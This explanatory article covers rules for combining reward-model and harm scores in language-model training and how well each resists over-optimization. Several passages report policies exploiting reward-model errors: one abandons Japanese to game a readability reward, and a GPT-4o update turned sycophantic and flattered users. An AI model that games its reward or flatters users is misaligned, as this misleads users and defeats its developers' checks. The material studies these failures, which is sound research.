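# Minimum, mean or maximum: combining reward model scores and harm scores

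## What scores are being combined, and why does the rule matter?

Developers score AI systems to train them and to decide whether to release them. One chatbot answer can get separate scores for helpfulness and for each of several kinds of harm, or five scores from five models that all estimate the same thing. Training requires a single number, as does any release decision that depends on a pass mark. An aggregation rule is the function that combines the scores into that number. It may take their mean, the lowest score (the minimum), the highest (the maximum) or a value in between, such as a quantile, or it may count one score only when another passes a threshold. The rule matters because the same scores can make an answer look good under one rule and unacceptable under another, and a model in training will drift towards answers that score well under the rule its developers chose.

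### Reward models

Many of the scores used in training come from reward models. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number estimating how good a response to a prompt is. It learns from comparisons in which a human or AI annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

The standard method, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step, assumes that each response has a hidden strength and that the annotator's choices reflect it with some noise. If the reward model gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that the annotator prefers the first is

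σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs.

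The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. This is harmless with one reward model but can be a problem with several. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pointed out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that each model's scores can be shifted by a different constant for each prompt, which makes the minimum or median of those scores meaningless. Suppose one model scores two responses 2 and 3, while another scores them 12 and 11. The models disagree about which response is better, but the minimum always comes from the first model, so the second has no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues removed the problem with a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Reward models that learn from labels on single responses ("toxic" or "not toxic") don't have this arbitrary constant, so they need no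 adjustment.

### Optimizing a policy against the score

The policy is the language model that developers train, or sample from to find high-scoring outputs. The simplest search method is best-of-n, which draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy's weights, but it changes the distribution of outputs, because the user sees only the highest-scoring responses. Researchers measure the size of the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For best-of-n, it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is 1.8 for 16 responses and 8.4 for 12,500, so best-of-n needs many more responses to produce a large change.

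Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most developers add a KL penalty, a training cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from its starting point. In the common form the policy receives

reward − β · log( probability under the new policy / probability under the starting policy ),

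where β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that the new policy produces far more readily than the old one did has to earn a correspondingly higher reward. Lambert describes this as the most popular safeguard in such training as of 2026.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws a group of responses to the same prompt. From each response's reward, it subtracts the group's average reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely, however high or low the whole group scored.

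### Over-optimization and the gold-reward experiment

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy trained to maximize its score will also exploit the model's errors. This leads to over-optimization, where the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

Measuring this with human judges would take a great many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

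Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward follows d(α − βd) under best-of-n, a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, and d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 responses, and it also fit a later run of 60,000. Larger proxies and more data both helped, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy, though Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

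The simplest kind of noise can't explain why the gold reward falls instead of leveling off. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy score is a real gain in the gold reward. The gold reward would therefore keep rising. A fall means either that the noise has a different distribution or that something besides noise contributes. Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be errors that appear as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model keeps scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps.

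Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make true quality fall. A reward model that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to show that the effect of errors depends on how they relate to the behaviour that optimization favours.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) ran a larger version of the experiment, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n with as many as 8,192 responses. The highest gold reward reached grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fits the smallest proxy almost as well, so the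 slowness is better established than the exact formula. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that newer reward models that reason in writing before giving a score beat simpler ones on validation tests, but that the advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them.

All of this concerns a single score. A natural response to an unreliable score is to collect more scores, and someone then has to choose a rule for combining them.

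### Where several scores come from

Suppose a developer has three scores, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, where higher is better. How the developer should interpret the 0.2 depends on how the scores were produced.

The scores may be several noisy measurements of one quality. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained a group of five reward models, called an ensemble, on the same data with the same settings. They varied only the random seed, which fixes the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. The members all estimate the same thing, so when they disagree at least one must be wrong, and the 0.2 may be either a mistake or the only correct score. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task at each of three model sizes, and found that accuracy on familiar data hardly varied among the 25, with a standard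 deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on two of the three tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time. An ensemble can also make a shared error, a scoring mistake that all its members make on the same response. In one example from Eisenstein and colleagues, every member gave a positive score to a long-winded reply that never answered the question.

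The scores may instead measure different qualities. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 using two scores for each response to a safety-related prompt. One reward model scored helpfulness from 0 to 1, and another scored compliance with the written policy for the relevant category of harm, such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content or privacy. The reward was the product of the two. Exact instructions for setting off a pyrotechnic charge can be very helpful and clearly violate policy, so a high helpfulness score and a low compliance score can both be right. Because the two scores don't estimate a single true value, averaging them wouldn't bring the developer closer to one. The developer has to decide how much helpfulness is worth how much harm, or whether to allow that trade at all.

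The last possibility is that the scores come from repeated trials of one system. Red-teamers, the people or programs that attack a model to find its weaknesses, try many times because a language model's output is partly random, and a request that fails once may succeed the next time. Each result is then something the system did, so a 0.2 that marks a harmful answer is not a measurement error, even if a hundred other answers are harmless. Yuan and colleagues' own evaluation also used repeated trials, though with ordinary ChatGPT prompts rather than attacks. They generated four independent completions for each of about 9,000 prompts and graded each completion as safe or unsafe. If exactly one of the four completions were unsafe for every prompt, 25% of completions would be unsafe, but 100% of prompts would count as unsafe under a rule that one unsafe completion is enough. Red-teamers use the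 term "attack success rate" both for the share of attempts that produce a harmful output and for the share of targets that yield one within a set number of attempts.

Real systems mix these cases. A developer might use five reward models for helpfulness and another five for each category of harm, then run the whole test a hundred times. The developer can use a different rule at each level.

### Minimum or maximum?

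Higher rewards are better and higher harm scores are worse, so the minimum of one corresponds to the maximum of the other. For example, OpenAI's safety scale runs from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Subtracting safety scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 from 1 gives harm scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. A cautious developer would use either the minimum safety score, 0.2, or the maximum harm score, 0.8, which amount to the same choice. In what follows, "the minimum rule" means using the lowest reward, or equivalently the highest harm score. Using the highest reward is the optimistic choice.

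Best-of-n also takes a maximum, but over responses. The aggregation rule first combines each response's scores, and best-of-n then keeps the response with the highest combined score. So a developer can use the minimum rule with best-of-n.

### What the policy learns from

The policy never sees the separate scores. Training passes on the combined number alone, so the rule decides which improvements earn credit. Consider a response that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and two ways to improve it:

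| Improvement | Gain in the mean | Gain in the minimum | Gain in the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness from 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Safety from 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 |

When the safety score is lower than the helpfulness score, the choice of rule determines which improvements increase the policy's reward. Under the mean, raising either score by the same amount increases the reward equally. Under the minimum, becoming more helpful doesn't increase the reward until the safety score catches up. Under the maximum, becoming safer doesn't increase it unless the safety score passes the helpfulness score.

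Later steps in training can lose still more information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when developers add up two pass-or-fail rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for a correct format, and give the total to GRPO. Suppose each group holds two responses. If one response passes neither test and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, which GRPO turns into −0.71 and +0.71. If the better response passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2, but GRPO turns them into the same two values, so the response gets no extra credit for passing the second test. If one response is correct but badly formatted and the other is wrong but well formatted, both total 1 and neither gets any credit. Larger groups preserve more distinctions, but still far fewer than the paper's alternative, which normalizes each reward separately before adding them.

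Developers of widely used products have also had trouble with combined rewards. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the mix of rewards. The update had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the shift the new signal caused.

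## What does each rule compute?

Let r₁ to rₖ be one response's k scores, where higher is better. The table gives each rule's formula and the credit it assigns to each score, which is how much the combined score rises per point of a small increase in that score, with the others fixed. In the two rows with a level α, m is αk rounded up to a whole number.

| Rule | Combined score | Credit |
|---|---|---|
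| Mean | (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k | 1/k for every score |
| Median | The middle score after sorting | 1 for the middle score |
| Minimum | The lowest score | 1 for the lowest score |
| Maximum | The highest score | 1 for the highest score |
| Lower quantile at level α | The m-th lowest score | 1 for that score |
| Lower-tail average at level α | The mean of the m lowest scores | 1/m for each of them |
| Variance penalty with weight λ | Mean − λ · variance | More for low scores, less (even negative) for high ones |
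| Soft minimum with parameter β | −β log( average of exp(−rᵢ/β) ) | Some for every score, most for the lowest |
| Gate at threshold t | r₁ if r₂ ≥ t, otherwise 0 | 1 for r₁, but only while r₂ passes |

The choice of rule can change a model's rank substantially. *E2A-Bench* (2026), which tests how reliably models reason from evidence in financial charts to a decision, scores each model by multiplying four component scores. One small model, Gemma-4-E2B-It, ranked 19th of 20 under the product but 6th under the mean, because its strong components offset its poor coverage of the evidence. The minimum gave an order closer to the product's (a correlation of 0.89, against 0.75 for the mean) but ignored any improvement outside a model's weakest component. The developers also compared models without combining the scores, ranking one above another only if it was at least as good on every component.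 This left 16 of the 20 models with no model ranked above them and ordered only about 2% of the pairs.

The lower quantile and the lower-tail average both depend on the lowest scores. With five scores and α = 0.4, the quantile is the second-lowest score, and the lower-tail average is the mean of the two lowest. The quantile doesn't reflect how bad the lowest score is. If that score falls from −2 to −20, the quantile stays the same, while the lower-tail average drops by 9. With k scores, the lower-tail average equals the mean at α = 1 and the minimum when α is 1/k or less. In *DARC*, a study of how to pick among candidate responses when raters disagree, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the lower-tail average as one of their baselines. They reworded each response several times without changing its meaning, scored every version with the same reward model, and averaged the lowest scores.

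### Five scores for two responses

Suppose an ensemble of five reward models scores two responses to the same prompt. Response A gets 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2. Response B gets 1.5 from every model.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1.5 | A |
| Median | 3 | 1.5 | A |
| Maximum | 3 | 1.5 | A |
| Second-lowest score | 3 | 1.5 | A |
| Average of the lowest two | 0.5 | 1.5 | B |
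| Minimum | −2 | 1.5 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0 | 1.5 | B |

Four models rate A well above B, and the fifth rates it far below. The rules that favour A give the fifth model's −2 little or no weight, while the rules that favour B let it outweigh the other four models' scores. The ten scores don't show whether the fifth model misread the response or detected a flaw the others missed, such as a fabricated source.

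A rule's settings matter as much as the choice of rule. Averaging the lowest three scores gives A 1.33, so B still wins, but averaging the lowest four gives A 1.75, so A wins. With a variance penalty, A wins if the weight is below 1/8 and loses if it is above.

When the scores measure risk instead of reward, the lowest score is the lenient choice. *DataShield* (2026) describes a method for finding fine-tuning examples that would make a language model less safe. Several source models each give every example a risk score. If the method uses the lowest of those scores, an example is rated risky only when every source model gives it a high score. If it uses the highest, one high score is enough. The experiment fixed how much data the method could remove or mask, then measured how harmful the fine-tuned models were. The mean gave the least harmful models in all eight comparisons, which covered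 four target models and two ways of removing data. For Phi-3 medium, with whole examples removed, the harm measure was 25.2 under the mean, 36.1 under the highest score and 41.2 under the lowest. The highest score probably did worse than the mean because the amount of data removed was fixed, so examples that a single source model wrongly rated as risky displaced riskier ones.

### The variance penalty

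The variance penalty starts from the mean and subtracts a multiple of the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean:

mean − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − mean)².

Coste and colleagues reason that when the members of an ensemble disagree about a response, one of them may be overrating it, and a policy that maximizes the mean will exploit that member. Subtracting the variance lowers the scores of responses the members disagree about. For A, four scores lie 1 above the mean and one lies 4 below it, so the variance is (4 · 1 + 16)/5 = 4. With a weight of 0.5, which worked best in their best-of-n experiments, A's combined score is 2 − 0.5 · 4 = 0.

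With a weight of 2, A's combined score is 2 − 8 = −6, which is below −2, the lowest score any model gave it. A's combined score falls below that minimum at any weight above 1.

The credit shows what goes wrong. For score i it equals

(1/k) · (1 − 2λ(rᵢ − mean)),

which turns negative once a score exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ). At a weight of 0.5, a small rise in one of A's 3s earns nothing, and the −2 gets all the credit. At a weight of 2, each of the 3s has a credit of −0.6. The policy could then raise its reward by making the response slightly worse in the view of the four models that liked it, simply because this would bring them closer to the fifth.

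The variance also can't distinguish a lone low score from a lone high one. A response C with scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 has the same mean (2) and variance (4) as A, so the two get the same combined score at every weight. Yet four models give C a modest score and one gives it a much higher score, as we would expect if C exploited one faulty reward model. In A, one model gives a much lower score than the others. The minimum does distinguish them, because it is −2 for A and 1 for C.

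Eisenstein and colleagues instead subtracted the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. For A that gives 2 − 2 = 0, the same result as subtracting half the variance, but the two penalties scale differently. If every model multiplied its scores by ten, A's mean and standard deviation would both be 20, so the combined score would still be 0. The variance would be 400, and subtracting half of it would give −180. A weight for the variance therefore makes sense only for scores on one scale, so a developer can't safely copy it from somebody else's experiment.

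Zou and colleagues also distinguish the two penalties by purpose. A penalty on the standard deviation gives a cautious estimate of a response's true average from a limited number of ratings, so it should shrink in proportion to one over the square root of that number. A penalty on the variance is meant to discourage disagreement itself, and more ratings don't reduce it.

### The soft minimum

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Coste and colleagues presented the three as separate methods.

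Imagine an adversary who can reweight the ensemble. The mean gives each of the k members a weight of 1/k. The adversary replaces these with weights q₁ to qₖ, which must still add up to 1, and tries to make the weighted average of the scores as low as possible. Moving away from equal weights has a price, β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the equal ones. The combined score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

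minimum over q of Σ qᵢrᵢ + β Σ qᵢ log(k·qᵢ).

At the best weights, shifting a little weight from one member to another can't lower the total. This requires rᵢ + β log(k·qᵢ) to be the same for every member, so qᵢ must be proportional to exp(−rᵢ/β), which gives more weight to members with lower scores.

Now let M be the average of exp(−rᵢ/β) over the k members. The weights satisfy log(k·qᵢ) = −rᵢ/β − log M. Putting this into the price turns it into −Σ qᵢrᵢ − β log M. The weighted average of the scores cancels, and what remains is the soft minimum:

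−β log M = −β log( (1/k) Σ exp(−rᵢ/β) ).

For response A with β = 1, the exponentials are exp(2) = 7.39 for the fifth model and exp(−3) = 0.05 for each of the other four. Their average is 1.52, and minus its logarithm is about −0.42. The adversary puts 97% of the weight on the fifth model, which lowers the weighted average to −1.87. Adding the penalty of 1.45 for changing the weights gives the same −0.42. B still scores 1.5, because reweighting five identical scores doesn't change their average. The adversary's weights are also the credits, so a policy trained on this rule would get 97% of its credit for A from the fifth model's score.

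The parameter β sets where the soft minimum falls between the mean and the minimum. When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from moving the weights, and the soft minimum becomes the mean. When β is close to zero, there is almost no penalty for reweighting, and all the weight goes to the member with the lowest score. The soft minimum is never more than β log k above that score. With five members the bound is 1.6β, so at β = 0.01 the soft minimum and the minimum are practically the same. In the example, B overtakes A once β falls below about 4.8.

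The variance penalty comes from an assumption about the shape of the scores. If they follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−r/β) is exactly exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

μ − σ²/(2β),

which is a variance penalty with weight 1/(2β). Five real scores don't form a normal distribution, so for an actual ensemble this is an approximation. The next table compares it with the exact soft minimum for response A.

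| β | Variance weight, 1/(2β) | Soft minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1.20 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −1.60 | −6 |

At β = 10 the soft minimum and the variance penalty nearly agree. At moderate values the variance penalty is too lenient on A because it doesn't account for how lopsided the scores are. The next term in the series that Hahami and colleagues derive depends on the average cubed distance from the mean, which is negative when the outlier is low. At small values the variance penalty is far too harsh and gives a result below every member's score. Hahami and colleagues plot the same failure for a ten-member ensemble in which eight members score a suspect response highly and two flag it. The soft minimum always stays between the lowest score and the mean. It also gives different scores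 to A and its mirror image C, which scores 1.22 at β = 1.

Hahami and colleagues set β, the strength of the penalty on reweighting, equal to the strength of the KL penalty on the policy, so the developer no longer has to tune a separate variance weight. They add that the two serve different purposes and need not be equal. Setting them equal looks impractical. Coste and colleagues trained policies with a KL penalty of 0.01 and variance weights such as 0.1 and 0.5. A β of 0.01 would require a variance weight of 50, which would give response A a score of −198. The exact soft minimum at that β is −1.98, so for scores like these, a developer who set the two equal would in effect be using the minimum.

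### The optimistic counterpart

Flipping two signs gives a soft maximum:

β log( (1/k) Σ exp(rᵢ/β) ).

This moves from the mean to the maximum as β shrinks, and at β = 1 it scores response A at 2.78. The formula can be derived from the best possible policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the developer isn't sure what r is, one natural step is to average that multiplier over the possible values of r. This gives the same policy as using the soft maximum as the reward. Exponentials grow faster than straight lines, so high values of r count for more than low ones, and uncertainty raises the score above the mean.

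Hahami and colleagues describe this as the right way to use an uncertain reward under their probabilistic assumptions, if robustness is not a concern. If a policy might exploit errors in the reward model, they recommend the soft minimum. The two formulas differ only in sign, and the choice of sign depends on what the developer thinks the disagreement means.

### Estimating the spread from five models

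Both the variance penalty and the soft minimum need an estimate of how uncertain the reward is, and ensembles are usually small. Hahami and colleagues warn that for normally distributed scores, the relative error of an estimated variance is about √(2/(k − 1)), where k is the number of ensemble members. This is 71% with five members, and reducing it to 20% would take 51.

The error is large enough to change decisions. Hahami and colleagues estimate variance by dividing by k − 1, the usual correction for small samples, which makes A's variance 5 instead of 4. If the true variance were 5, an estimate from five new models would typically be off by about 3.5. With a weight of 0.5, the combined score would then be off by about 1.8, while the means of A and B differ by only 0.5.

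Computing the soft minimum directly from the five scores gives a result that is too high on average, because a small ensemble tends to miss the worst scores. The error is larger when the spread of the scores is large compared with β. At small β, the result also depends heavily on a single very low score. Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles because, they argue, five scores are too few to estimate anything more detailed than the variance. That advice is reasonable when β is large compared with the spread, although the two formulas nearly agree in that case. When β is small, the direct formula looks like the safer default because, unlike the variance penalty, it can't fall below the lowest score.

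Zou and colleagues use the direct formula to take the soft minimum twice, first over several scores from each reward model and then over the reward models. Their parameter is the reciprocal of β, so large values mean more caution. They also calculate a risk premium, which is how far each soft minimum falls below the corresponding mean. For response A at β = 1 the risk premium is 2.42, and for B it is zero. In one version of their method, a response is eligible only if its risk premium stays under a fixed limit for every reward model. If no response qualifies, all are eligible.

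### Gates

That eligibility limit is a gate. Developers more often use gates to combine scores for different qualities. In Liu and colleagues' rule for two rewards, the first reward keeps its value if the second is at least t, and becomes zero otherwise. The second reward usually still counts separately.

Suppose a rule adds the helpfulness score to the safety score only when safety is at least 0.5, and otherwise uses the safety score alone. A response with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.4 then gets a total of 0.4, and making it more helpful doesn't change that. Raising its safety to 0.49 adds only 0.09, but raising it to 0.5 adds the entire helpfulness score as well, for a total of 1.4. Above the threshold, an increase in either score raises the total by the same amount. Most of the incentive is therefore to cross the threshold, but a policy whose responses all fall well short of it may never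 produce one that earns the larger reward.

The formula also assumes that zero is a bad score, which is true when helpfulness is scored between 0 and 1. But many reward models can produce negative scores. A response that fails the gate then gets a zero and ranks above a response that passes with a score of −1. Whether zero is good or bad depends on where it happens to fall in the model's range of scores.

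### Scores that start from different places

Comparison training leaves this starting point open, as Lambert's derivation implies, and each reward model can settle on a different one for each prompt.

Suppose the fifth model in the example adds 10 to every score for this prompt. It still scores B 3.5 points higher than A. Response A's scores are now 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8, and response B's are 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 11.5.

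| Rule | A and B before | A and B after |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 and 1.5 | 4 and 3.5 |
| Minimum | −2 and 1.5 | 3 and 1.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0 and 1.5 | 2 and −4.5 |
| Soft minimum, β = 1 | −0.42 and 1.5 | 3.22 and 1.72 |

Under the mean, both responses rise by 2 and A stays ahead by 0.5, but every cautious rule in the table reverses its choice. The minimum no longer reflects the fifth model's low score for A, because that model's scores are now higher than all the others. The variance penalty goes wrong because the five models' scores for B, which originally agreed, now vary more than their scores for A.

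Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each judge's score as the sum of the response's true quality, an offset that depends on the judge and the prompt, and an error that depends on the response. When a developer averages the judges' scores, the offsets add the same constant to every response to a prompt, so they don't affect which response has the highest mean. But measured disagreement includes the spread of the offsets as well as the spread of the errors, so a rule that penalizes disagreement partly penalizes differences in the judges' scales that are unrelated to the response.

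Calibrating each judge once, over all prompts together, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a judge scores 10 points too high on cooking questions and 10 points too low on legal ones, with equal numbers of each. Its errors cancel in the overall average, so subtracting that average doesn't correct them. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, but this solves the problem only when the combined score is a mean. With the minimum, the offsets have already determined which judge's score is used before GRPO subtracts anything.

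One remedy is Eisenstein and colleagues' training penalty, which pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Changing the constant doesn't affect predictive accuracy, so even a very small penalty is enough to determine its value. Each model's zero point for a prompt is then roughly the quality of a typical pair of responses to that prompt in the training data. On new prompts, the remedy still depends on the models generalizing in similar ways.

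The other remedy, centering, needs no retraining. For each prompt, the developer subtracts each model's average score across the candidate responses from that model's scores. With A and B as the only candidates, the first four models each give A 0.75 and B −0.75, and the fifth gives A −1.75 and B 1.75. These numbers are the same with or without the fifth model's added 10 points. The minimum is −1.75 for A and −0.75 for B, so B wins again.

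Centering can remove useful information, as its effect on the variance penalty shows. Before the shift, the penalty favoured B because all five models had scored B at 1.5. After centering, B's scores range from −0.75 to 1.75, its variance equals A's, and the penalty favours A. If the models shared a common zero to begin with, their agreement on B was informative and centering has discarded it. If they didn't, the agreement was a coincidence and the developer loses nothing. Centering always makes the variances equal when there are only two candidates, but the effect is weaker with a larger set.

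### Scores that are spread more widely

Differences in the models' starting points don't affect which response has the higher mean, but differences in spread can. Suppose two models each score response A 1 point above response B, and a third scores B 5 points above A. B then has the higher mean. That would be reasonable if the third model's larger gap reflected stronger evidence. If the gap is larger only because that model uses a scale five times as wide, the model gets five times the weight for no good reason.

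*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) calculates how strongly each reward influences training when GRPO adds several together. If the rewards are unrelated, the correlation between one reward and the final training signal is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. In the paper's simulation, two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, so their total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The reward with the larger standard deviation therefore has a correlation of 0.98 with the training signal, and the other has a correlation of 0.20. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards, where the one with the largest scale accounts for 91% of the total's variance.

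The reward with the widest spread may also be the least informative. In another experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained a small network to choose among 50 options using three noisy rewards. Two were centred on the true value of the chosen option, with noise of standard deviation 10 for one and 0.1 for the other. GRPO followed the noisier of these two and learned little or only slowly from the more precise one.

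The same pattern appeared in English-to-Japanese translation, where one reward measured accuracy and the other measured how easy the Japanese was to read. The readability scores varied more. One Llama-3.2-3B policy trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In one case it returned a simplified English sentence, which the readability measure scored at 0.99. A separate language model judge preferred this policy's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time.

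The usual fix is to standardize each reward before adding them, by subtracting its mean over the group of responses to a prompt and dividing by its standard deviation in that group. Two unrelated rewards then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the training signal, whatever their original scales. Ichihara and colleagues prove that rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change the resulting order of the responses. In the translation experiment, standardizing raised the judge's preference for the Llama policy from 36% to 69%. Liu and colleagues standardize in the same way, then rescale the total across the whole training batch so that it doesn't grow as developers add rewards. When they left out this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

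Zou and colleagues standardize each reward model's scores before applying the soft minimum. The minimum also requires standardized scores, because if the scores are only centered, a model with a wide scale still produces most of the very low scores and so determines which responses the rule treats as the worst.

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards raise each other's weight in the sum even after standardizing. In the extreme case, where two of three standardized rewards are identical and the third is unrelated, the duplicated reward has a correlation of 0.89 with the total and the unrelated one 0.45. A developer who adds a second measure of politeness roughly doubles the weight on politeness, perhaps without meaning to.

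Standardizing can also magnify trivial differences. If a model scores two responses 0.500 and 0.501, standardizing turns these into −0.71 and +0.71, as it would for scores of 0 and 1. With only two candidates, the standardized scores always differ by the same amount, so they show only which response each model prefers. Because the calculation uses all the candidates for a prompt, it can't score a response on its own.

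For this reason, standardized scores are unsuitable for gates and release decisions. A response with a harm score of 0.8 gets a good standardized score if the rest of its group scores 0.9, but it may still be far too harmful to show anyone. A threshold needs scores with a fixed meaning, which reward models trained on labels for single responses come closer to providing. Alternatively, Afrin and Shihab suggest using held-out data to learn a mapping from each judge's raw output to a common target. They caution that converting the scores to ranks isn't enough, because the gap between first and second place can represent a large difference in quality for one judge and almost none for another.

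## Which rule best resists over-optimization in experiments?

In most experiments, an ensemble resists over-optimization better than a single reward model, but no rule for combining the members' scores has consistently worked best. With small reward models and noisy synthetic labels, the minimum and the variance penalty worked better than the mean. With larger reward models and human labels, the mean usually worked best by a small margin, and varying the members' pretraining often helped more than changing the rule. The policy still learned to exploit mistakes that every member shared.

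Most of the evidence comes from two studies from late 2023. They reached different conclusions about how much an ensemble can reduce over-optimization, and later work has only partly settled the question.

### Noisy labels and heavy search

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment with public models, using a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. The gold reward came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model in AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for simulating human feedback. This gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the five members of each ensemble learned from its labels. Most members had 44 million parameters, but some experiments used members with 7 million or 1.3 billion.

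Human annotators often disagree a quarter of the time or more. To imitate this, Coste and colleagues made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped. The noise was also useful because they found it hard to produce over-optimization with best-of-n when the labels were clean.

The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which took about 700 hours on an A100 chip for 1,000 prompts. The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all raised the final gold reward over the average for a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold reward under the mean peaked and then declined as n grew, but it did not decline under the minimum or the variance penalty.

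The rules look much closer when compared by win rate. Coste and colleagues also counted how often each rule's choice had a higher gold reward than a single reward model's choice for the same prompt. With noisy labels and 12,500 responses, the mean won 57.8% of these comparisons, the minimum 58.3% and the variance penalty 58.2%. Each figure varied by about a percentage point depending on which single model was used. A win rate ignores the size of each win or loss, so the mean may have made a few very bad choices that lowered its average reward but hardly changed its win rate.

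The rules differed more in reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard algorithm for this kind of training, for 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimization but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without notably lowering gold reward. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward. With noisy labels, the mean worked best with a KL penalty of 0.1, ten times what the minimum and the variance penalty needed.

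With 7-million-parameter reward models and noisy labels, a policy trained on the mean beat policies trained on a single reward model only 50.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance penalty. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the mean won 56.2% of the time and the variance penalty 63.1%. These figures varied by three or four points depending on which single model was used for comparison. In best-of-n with noisy labels, the variance penalty led the mean by at most 3.6 points across the three model sizes.

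Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble's members disagreed about the policy's responses. With clean labels, the variance nearly tripled while the policy trained on the mean. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew about 2.5-fold under the mean, but by only about 20% under a variance penalty with a weight of 0.1. This fits their explanation that a policy trained on the mean learns to produce responses that one member overrates. The smaller increase under the penalty would be weak evidence on its own, because a policy trained to keep the variance low will do so whether or not the variance reflects errors, but judged by the gold reward, avoiding disagreement did help in this experiment.

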